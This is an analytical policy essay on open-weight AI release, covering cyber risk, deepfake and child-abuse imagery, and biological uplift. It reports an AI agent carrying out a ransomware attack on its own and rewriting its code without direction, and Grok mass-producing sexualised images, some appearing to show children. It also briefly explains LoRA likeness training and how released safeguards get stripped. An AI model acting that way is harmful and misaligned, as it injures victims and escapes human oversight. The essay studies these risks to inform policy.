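A criminal who wants to break into a company by email might use a model to search social media for employees, pick out those who share a lot about themselves, and write each of them a personal message. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that none of these tasks is malicious by itself. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesman or a criminal, and the model can't distinguish between them. If its developer trains it to refuse such requests, it will turn away salesmen, and the criminal will split up or rephrase the request. They think better defences act later in the attack, such as mail filters, browsers that block fake websites, secure operating systems and trained staff.

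If safety training stops few determined criminals anyway, little is lost when users strip it out of an open model.

But phishing is an unusually favourable example. The purpose of a request for a working attack on a particular hospital's software is much clearer. Developers of hosted models also have controls besides refusals. They can look at all the requests from one account together, and may recognise a harmful chain of tasks even when each request looks innocent. Brooks defends open release, but grants in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions measurably lower several kinds of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that safety training deters casual attackers. They have a strong argument that society needs mail filters whatever developers do, but it does not show that hosted controls add nothing once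 the filters are in place.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Researchers have published the main techniques, a state can easily afford to train a model, and rival states can match the best models within months. To keep an AI capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who proposes restricting open weights to say how many of the later restrictions they would accept.

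They call measures of this kind extraordinary interventions, and give three marks by which to recognise them:

- the measure is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates rather than harm that has happened;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that somebody else might misuse;
- it bypasses the normal process of lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

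The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. He lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. The restriction had all three marks, while a ban on open weights that Congress had debated and passed would have only the first two. A voluntary scheme under which companies show the government new models before release is much milder, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it could be useful.

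The three marks do not separate restriction from resilience as neatly as this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Like restriction, a law requiring such screening would be precautionary and would burden firms and customers who don't intend to attack anyone. The screening is preferable because it costs little and honest customers still get what they ordered. This is a judgement about costs and benefits, and it cannot be made from the three marks alone.

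The third premise also gives only weak support for immediate release, because a delay of a few months can help defenders a lot. Aspen Digital puts the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit at 43 days. A three-month delay is about twice that, so defenders who had the model during the delay could find and fix many flaws before attackers got it. The delay achieves very little if nobody gives defenders the model, or if system owners never patch their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early testing can give defenders time and that restricted access may help in the short run. Their premise therefore supports giving defenders a head start and publishing afterwards better than it supports publishing on the first day.

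### Encryption, bug-finding tools and worms

In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It controlled exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

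Encryption is a good precedent for open weights in two respects. Encryption software, like a set of weights, is easy to copy, as protesters showed by printing an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Officials also worried about criminals while underestimating what everyone else would do with the technology. But encryption hides what a criminal writes, whereas a model that finds and exploits software flaws does part of the criminal's work. The choice of precedents may also be biased, since anyone choosing them today knows which technologies turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor do include dynamite, which turned out differently. After it made terrorism easier, the US government expanded its surveillance, and people largely accepted this. Leaving a dangerous tool available can therefore also reduce people's freedom, if the government watches them instead of restricting the tool.

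Automated bug-finding tools are the closest precedent because the new models also find bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Both have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for much of their development and partly because a system's owner can test it from the inside.

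A fuzzer only finds faults, though. A skilled person then has to judge whether a fault is useful, build an attack around it and carry it out, and few people can. Some AI systems can now do these later steps. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what is probably the first documented case of an AI agent conducting a ransomware attack from start to finish. During the attack, the agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds without human direction. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk here, on the assumption that the offence-defence balance would not shift dramatically. One attack does not prove that the balance has shifted, but older tools such as fuzzers are no longer sufficient evidence that it is stable.

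Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet. Companies responded by making software safer. They improved browsers and operating systems, tested their products automatically, distributed fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Defenders can evidently recover from a bad start, but Narayanan and Kapoor recall 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines, and think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. Defenders also have less time now. Aspen Digital cites a tracker in which the average gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack is under one day.

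All three precedents come from computing, where victims can often restore what they have lost. Narayanan and Kapoor's closest example to a weapon is a 1995 bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The bill is a good precedent for punishing intent rather than banning information, but a weaker one for AI models, which, unlike web pages, can answer follow-up questions and help a beginner correct mistakes.

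### Resilience in practice

For a hospital, resilience against cyberattacks means finding flaws in its systems before criminals do, fixing them, and being able to keep treating patients if an attack succeeds anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted practice attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, many of which cannot defend themselves now. They also want rewards for experts who report flaws in products made outside the technology industry, and early warning systems that spread news of an attack quickly.

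In biology, a person who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments and companies can make these harder to obtain by screening DNA orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. They can also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to see where the controls fail. These controls work equally well against someone who learned from a textbook, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

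That conclusion goes too far. Suppose that screening misses one dangerous order in a hundred. If AI leads ten times as many people to try, ten times as many will get through, even if screening is as good as before. Controls on materials are also a form of nonproliferation, applied to DNA and equipment instead of models. They are more likely to work than controls on weights because nobody can copy a physical object the way they can copy a file, which is also why controls on uranium worked.

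In cybersecurity, fixing flaws is slower than finding them. In spring 2026, as part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its hosted model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Aspen Digital, the model flagged 23,019 flaws, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and serious, and by 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The figures come from Anthropic, which did not publish the underlying data. They date from a few weeks after it announced the model, so maintainers have probably patched more since.

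A well-staffed organisation can do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter 94*. But Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that such improvements do not spread from the strongest organisations to the rest, most of which will stay unpatched for years. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks adds, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, that operators of power plants and water systems often go years without updating their software because they fear an update could stop it working with other equipment or set off a chain of failures.

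This is a serious problem for the claim that open models help defenders. An attacker can use a single working flaw at once, whereas a defender has to fix it on every machine. The best reply is that keeping a model private does not get those machines patched either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, the poorly defended organisations need help whether or not the next model's weights are released.

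Governments have been slow to build resilience. When Narayanan presented *AI as Normal Technology* at a World Bank conference, his slide on catastrophic risk read "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026 he and Kapoor were calling the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They blamed a political system with too many vetoes and procedures, and had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides want, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In July the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of software flaws. Aspen Digital found little public detail on how Gold Eagle would check and prioritise fixes, or help organisations that could not afford to make them.

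Narayanan and Kapoor reply that relying on restriction would be worse. If one technical advance made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had depended on keeping them scarce would have no other protection. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but governments can restrict some models and strengthen defences at the same time. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on restriction may draw money and attention away from defence, which is plausible but not inevitable. The 2 June executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models also told the government's cybersecurity agency to help states and infrastructure operators get defensive tools.

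Narayanan and Kapoor also see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But hospitals, schools and taxpayers then have to pay for it, while the developer keeps its share of the benefit from the release. In 2025 they suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A similar tax could pay for patches.

### What openness adds

The fullest recent list of benefits is in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July hosted on Microsoft's website. Nvidia's copy lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. The letter came out four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed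 over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic had not, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

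The first benefit the signatories cite is competition. A university or small business can build on an open model without training one or paying for the best closed model for every task, and this also puts pressure on the prices of chips, cloud services and applications. Critics object that free models could destroy the income that pays for the next generation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for the best closed models if they are worth it, and that if customers switch, they have judged that the extra quality was not worth the price. This reply works when the open developer has paid for its own research, but it is weaker when the developer has copied a rival's progress cheaply, because the rival may then stop investing even though customers value its models.

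Privacy is the most certain of the benefits. A hospital that uses a hosted model has to trust the developer's promise about what happens to patients' records. If the hospital runs an open model on its own servers, the records don't have to leave the building. Brooks also stresses that people can adapt open models to the fields they know. In August 2025 he counted 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which shows a great deal of experimentation. The letter also claims that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, but popular open models can create them too, because a weakness in Qwen could pass to many of the models derived from it.

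The signatories compare outside inspection of open models to that of open-source software, which anyone can examine and repair. The comparison is only partly right. Outside researchers can test an open model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that without open models, only staff at a few companies could do serious safety research. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights, as a programmer reads source code, to see whether someone has hidden a harmful instruction in them.

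Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of abilities that attackers can get. Hugging Face profits from open models, but an attack on its own servers in July 2026 illustrates the point. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Aspen Digital, they instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. Trusted access might also have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack. Open models can also make defence cheaper. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes a security firm, Aisle, that combines closed models with open ones it has trained on its own expertise, and searches well-protected software for flaws at a fraction of the usual cost.

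The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But all their examples of threats and defences come from cybersecurity. They do not mention biological weapons, where a defender gains much less from having the attacker's model. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not suggest what evidence would justify a restriction.

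### Release as the default

Brooks comes closer to providing a standard. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. He would make exceptions for tools whose only plausible use is breaking the law. He thinks the case for a restriction must consider how much confidence the estimates of a harm's probability and size deserve, as well as the product of the two. In his view, the evidence on AI supports little confidence. For example, the international expert panel wrote in its 2025 report that AI's real-world effect on people trying to make pandemic pathogens was unclear.

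He also thinks that precautionary rules burden open developers more. A company that hosts its model can comply with licensing rules and manage liability for misuse because it controls who uses the model, but a company that publishes weights can't do either. Applying the same rules to both would therefore force everyone else to rent the best models from a few large firms.

Brooks's argument is weakest where it treats low confidence in a risk estimate as a reason to think the risk is small, since the true risk could be higher than the estimate as well as lower. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators dismissed forecasts of a global COVID-19 pandemic as dependent on unproven assumptions, and anyone who waited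 for proof waited too long. The example has some force, though epidemiologists had data on earlier pandemics, and there are no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from.

Some of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. But in May 2026 Google's threat researchers stopped an attacker who was using a previously unknown software flaw, and they believed AI had helped develop the attack. Brooks's claim now needs new evidence, at least for cyberattacks.

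His standard does not always favour openness either. Generators of fake intimate images already have identifiable victims, so restricting these tools could meet even a strict demand for evidence. The legal review Jotwell similarly notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

Brooks favors "open by default", but if necessary he would require developers of the most advanced models to get outside tests before release, share the results with government institutes and write down why they decided to publish. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes similar tests but would allow a model, open or closed, onto the market only if it passed. The main difference is that under Brooks's proposal, a developer whose model did badly could still publish it after explaining why, unless the government had enough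 evidence to stop it.

### If AI is not normal

Thompson denies the first premise. As Narayanan and Kapoor report his argument, AI is abnormal because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, so governments are justified in stopping companies from releasing some products. They reply that general defences are useful precisely when nobody can predict the next danger. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack that no one foresaw. Such defences work against harms whose effects resemble those of earlier ones, but a laboratory cannot screen orders for a sequence that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous.

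The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. Defences such as mail filters would then fail, just as a good password does not stop a national intelligence service. Spy agencies need loyal staff as well as strong locks, and the group thinks people will likewise have to be sure of a very capable AI system's goals.

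Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations give a system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly with the help of AI. This answer may work for a bank or a hospital, but it is poorly suited to open weights, because anyone who downloads a public model, however careless, can give it whatever powers they like without testing it first.

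Some people accept much of this conclusion even though they don't think AI is an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI's abnormality makes it even more important not to slow down defence while adversaries improve their attacks. But defenders can have powerful models without everyone else having the weights. The post also calls for the United States and its allies to keep control over the direction of AI, which is hard to reconcile with publishing models for the whole world.

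Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about open release than many of these exchanges suggest. They divide resilience measures into four groups. Three of these, which include research funding, early warning and whistleblower protection, they consider worthwhile whatever AI turns out to be. They put open releases in the fourth group, whose measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, though a government could change course only on future releases.

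## Mundane harms that open release makes worse

Narayanan and Kapoor defend open language models but are much less comfortable with open image generators. In Princeton Engineering's 2024 essay *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, they report very little evidence that open language models help criminals more than closed ones do. They think the evidence already shows a significant extra risk from open image and voice generators. Their main example is fake intimate images, which people have widely made with offshoots of the open model Stable Diffusion.

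### How a general model learns one face

A general image generator can draw a convincing stranger, but it doesn't know what most private individuals look like. To get a particular person's likeness, a user has to train the model further on photographs of that person. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Suppose that one layer of the model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, called W. Ordinary retraining would adjust all 16 million. LoRA instead trains two thin grids, B with 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,000 columns. The adapted layer is then:

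**W + BA**

Multiplying B by A gives a correction for each of the 16 million weights, although B and A together contain only 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. An ordinary home computer can do this, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily. Anyone who already has the general model can add the file to it.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found deepfake creators who said they had used as few as 20 photographs. According to one tutorial, a user could get results in 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they did not verify these claims.

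### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and his co-authors studied Civitai, a website where people share adapted image models. They collected the records of every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the models depicted people who were not widely known, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

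These figures do not show how many fake intimate images exist. A single download can produce thousands of pictures or none, and the study's count leaves out models that people shared privately. Only about 15% of the models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude". But Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words.

The researchers also examined 15,349 adapted versions of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions and labelled by hand the versions meant to depict a real person. About 96% of the people depicted were women.

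| Model family | Versions examined | Meant to depict a real person | Downloads of these from Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,049 |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

Flux came out in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion. By December, the Flux models of real people had almost as many downloads as the Stable Diffusion ones. Some creators probably just switched to the better model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month Flux appeared and reached almost 2,400 in December. Civitai itself was growing, so the timing doesn't prove that Flux was the cause, but it is unusually direct evidence of marginal risk, the harm a new open model adds when people already have a similar one.

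### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess child sexual abuse images and get them taken down. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), the analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 to show realistic abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026 the analysts found 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Some of the images showed children under two, according to the charity's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (October 2026).

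The trend is uneven. The total for 2025 was only 14% higher than for 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Since there were hardly any videos in 2024, the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third in 2025. The latest figures therefore compare 2026 with a low year, though the 2026 pace is also well above that of 2024. The counts include only what analysts can find, so they miss material that people keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted channels.

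Open models matter more here than in most kinds of misuse. The charity calls them the tool of choice for offenders, because they run offline and nobody monitors them. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark-web forum, including some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims. Analysts have also seen offenders warn each other against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could trace their users. Some forums ban members who use such tools. Hosting a model therefore deters the most careful offenders, but they can still use open models.

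### Two hosted tools that failed

In 2024, people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift. Narayanan and Kapoor say the problem was quickly fixed, and that no such fix is possible for an open model. The fix could stop people from making more images with that tool, but it could not remove copies already saved or stop anyone from moving to an offshoot of Stable Diffusion.

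The failure of Grok, xAI's chatbot, was far larger. On 29 December 2025, Grok began letting users of the social network X edit images, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X in that time, and used AI to help classify the sample.

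The estimate for sexualised images is more precise than the one for children. About 65% of the sample must have been sexualised, and with 20,000 images the sampling error on that share is under one percentage point. The main doubt is over what counts as "sexualised". The figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of AI images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in all of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the foundation uses a stricter legal test and counts only what it finds, but it does show that a hosted tool can do harm on this scale when its owner leaves the safeguards weak. Grok was also easier to use than any open model, because nobody had to install or train anything, and the results appeared on a social network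 with a large audience.

xAI had all the control that a developer gives up when it publishes weights, but used it late and only in part. On 9 January, X claimed to have limited image editing to paying users, though others could still do it, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). X restricted the feature further on 14 January. Even then, the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29% were still on X the next day, as South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports.

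A company that keeps its model closed can stop this kind of abuse, but only if it chooses to or a regulator forces it to. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, welcomed X's restrictions but continued its investigation, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). Ofcom had a company to investigate in that case, but even if every hosted service had excellent safeguards, people could still use the models they have already downloaded from Civitai.

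### Fraud and impersonation

The case against open weights is weaker for fraud because, as with phishing emails, almost any hosted model will write a plausible message from a bank. An open model hides how many messages a criminal produces, which helps a large operation more than a lone scammer. But both still need victims' contact details, a way to send the messages and a bank account to receive the money, all of which investigators can target.

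Impersonation is closer to the case of intimate images. A hosted voice service can require proof that a speaker has consented before it copies their voice, and can keep records of what it produces. Someone who runs an open voice model on a laptop can avoid both. The models of celebrities on Civitai could also produce a fake endorsement as easily as a nude picture. It is hard to say how much impersonation fraud depends on open models, because a woman who hears her son's voice asking for money cannot tell what software produced it. A scammer could do just as well with a hosted service that doesn't ask for proof of consent.

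Banks can sometimes stop or refund a payment, so much fraud can be repaired afterwards. Extortion with fake intimate images combines financial harm with image abuse, and a victim who pays cannot be sure the blackmailer will delete the images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) says that under-18s in Britain made more reports of sexual extortion in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though it is unclear how many of those cases involved faked pictures.

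### Rules for websites and apps

Civitai's record suggests that websites can do a lot when they try. It bans photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to make them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built to produce abuse material. Yet it left up tens of thousands of models of adult celebrities, because its rules covered the pictures on display and not what a model could produce. A creator could advertise a model with a clothed portrait, and users could then make nude images with it.

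Stricter enforcement looks manageable. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models, about half had shared only one, and the other 1,400 or so had shared 96% of the models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning repeat offenders and requiring evidence that the person depicted consented. Cutting off payments would probably achieve much less, since the celebrity models had earned only about $1,500 in total tips.

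Some creators would move to private groups or the dark web, as the makers of child abuse models have. But a mildly determined person who wants a picture of a colleague would no longer find the tools to make one through an ordinary search. The Internet Watch Foundation also wants a ban on "nudify" apps, which undress a person in a photograph and require no skill. Regulators can find these apps easily because the apps have to be visible to attract customers.

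### Criminal law and the European ban

Britain has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material, or to distribute such a model. Developing one carries a sentence of up to five years. The law applies only to tools with no lawful purpose, for which Brooks also makes an exception, and does not restrict general image generators.

American law has more gaps. As of March 2026, no federal law explicitly covered models built to make abuse images, though prosecutors could charge people who produced the images. One district court had suggested that the Constitution might protect private possession of AI-generated abuse images.

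In 2024, after fake sexual images spread through the military and more than 200 schools and universities, South Korea made it a crime to possess or view them and raised the sentence for making or sharing them to seven years. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Police can identify a boy who targets his classmates much more easily than an anonymous member of a dark-web forum, so criminal law may work best against teenagers, for whom long sentences are least appropriate.

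The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate proposal, still under negotiation in March, would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute models designed to make child abuse material.

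The ban should be easiest to enforce against companies like xAI, which run a service that regulators can order them to change. When someone runs an adapted model on his own laptop, the authorities have nothing to inspect until an image turns up. The hardest question is how much to expect from a developer that published a general image model someone else then adapted.

### Filtering the training data or withholding the model

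A developer could try to publish a model that never learned to make child sexual abuse images. Removing these images from the training data is essential but not enough because, as the Internet Watch Foundation points out, a model that has learned what a child is and what sexual activity is can combine the two. The developer would have to remove one of these concepts almost entirely, most plausibly by leaving out all sexual imagery, and the model would lose some lawful uses.

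It is uncertain how long such a gap would last once the weights were public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* collects research suggesting that filtering out a whole field of science can make a model resist later retraining, but that filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Sexual imagery may be more like toxic language, since a user can supply what is missing with a set of pictures. The realistic aim is therefore to make retraining laborious. That could still be worthwhile, because the present boom depends on retraining being almost effortless.

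A developer that withholds the weights avoids this problem but also deprives honest users of them. Most of the Flux models that Hawkins and colleagues examined did not depict real people, and artists, teachers and advertisers use such tools every day. Since older generators are already in circulation, withholding would probably prevent the most harm when a model can do something that no open model can yet do well, such as generate realistic video. The Internet Watch Foundation expects offenders with open tools to benefit from advances that appear first in closed ones, and thinks the gap between the two is narrowing. Before publishing a powerful video generator, a developer should at least have filtered its training data and checked how much effort it takes to undo the filtering.

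### Victims whose images nobody can recall

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society should address these harms downstream. They think a crackdown on platforms that distribute intimate images is much more justified, and easier to enforce, than rules about who may develop or release a model. Downstream work does help. Under-18s in Britain can report a sexual image of themselves to Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline. If the image is illegal, analysts try to get it taken down, and can sometimes block it before anyone posts it. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports that included images the child believed were faked, by AI or otherwise, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

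But blocking only works on images that somebody has already found, and an adapted model can always make a new one. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained models on those images and given the models away, so even if analysts removed every existing picture of her, strangers could make more. In a 2017 survey of survivors whose abuse had been recorded, nearly 70% said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said it had already happened. The survey predates these models and concerns recordings of real abuse, so it does not measure the effect of fakes. But it shows that the harm continues as long as the victim believes copies are circulating, whether or not a court has punished anyone.

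Downstream enforcement therefore works well against much fraud but only partly against fake intimate images. If a girl's classmates are passing one around, enforcement can reduce the number of people who see it, which matters a great deal to her, but she cannot be certain that the image is gone.

Restricting new releases would not help Olivia either, because the models that depict her already exist. It could protect people nobody has targeted yet, and the rise in uploads after Flux suggests that there are many of them. They are easy to leave out of a release decision because they cannot be identified in advance, whereas the artists and companies waiting for the weights can argue for release.

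## The case against open release if harm could be catastrophic

Fake intimate images harm many people, but developers and governments can learn from each case before the next model appears. Some opponents of open release fear a misuse so deadly that a lesson learned afterwards would come too late. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI models will give people real uplift towards mass harm, mainly by helping them make biological weapons or attack vital systems such as power and water.
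2. Some people would use that help.
3. Safeguards do not survive the release of a model's weights.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. Defence lags behind attack, so giving defenders the same model would not cancel out the danger.

If all five hold, developers should not publish the weights of models with these abilities. The argument does not apply to weaker models.

### What the argument would restrict

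Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes all five premises seriously but rejects a ban on open models. Anthropic published his reasons in late July 2026, after reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argues that such a ban would do nothing about terrorists, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a risk to which he thinks open weights are irrelevant.

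If a government kept models that failed such tests off the market, some open models could never be released. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) calls the statement ambiguous for a similar reason. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced AI much as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They want states to agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. They think releasing such a model publicly could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons.

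### 153 novices in a laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says the best models score up to 60% above its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But making a biological weapon takes hands-on work, and a person can know a procedure without being able to carry it out.

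In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the practical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had no teacher and had to work out which materials they needed.

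The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants used a virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting the cells to produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial could have missed a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

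The AI group also showed signs of a modest benefit. About 69% of them grew the cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit.

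The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

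The companies' safety filters were off, so the participants had roughly what a criminal would get from an equally capable open model with its safeguards stripped out. A criminal would also have to find a laboratory, buy the materials and avoid attention, but could spend much longer on the work than eight weeks of half-days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

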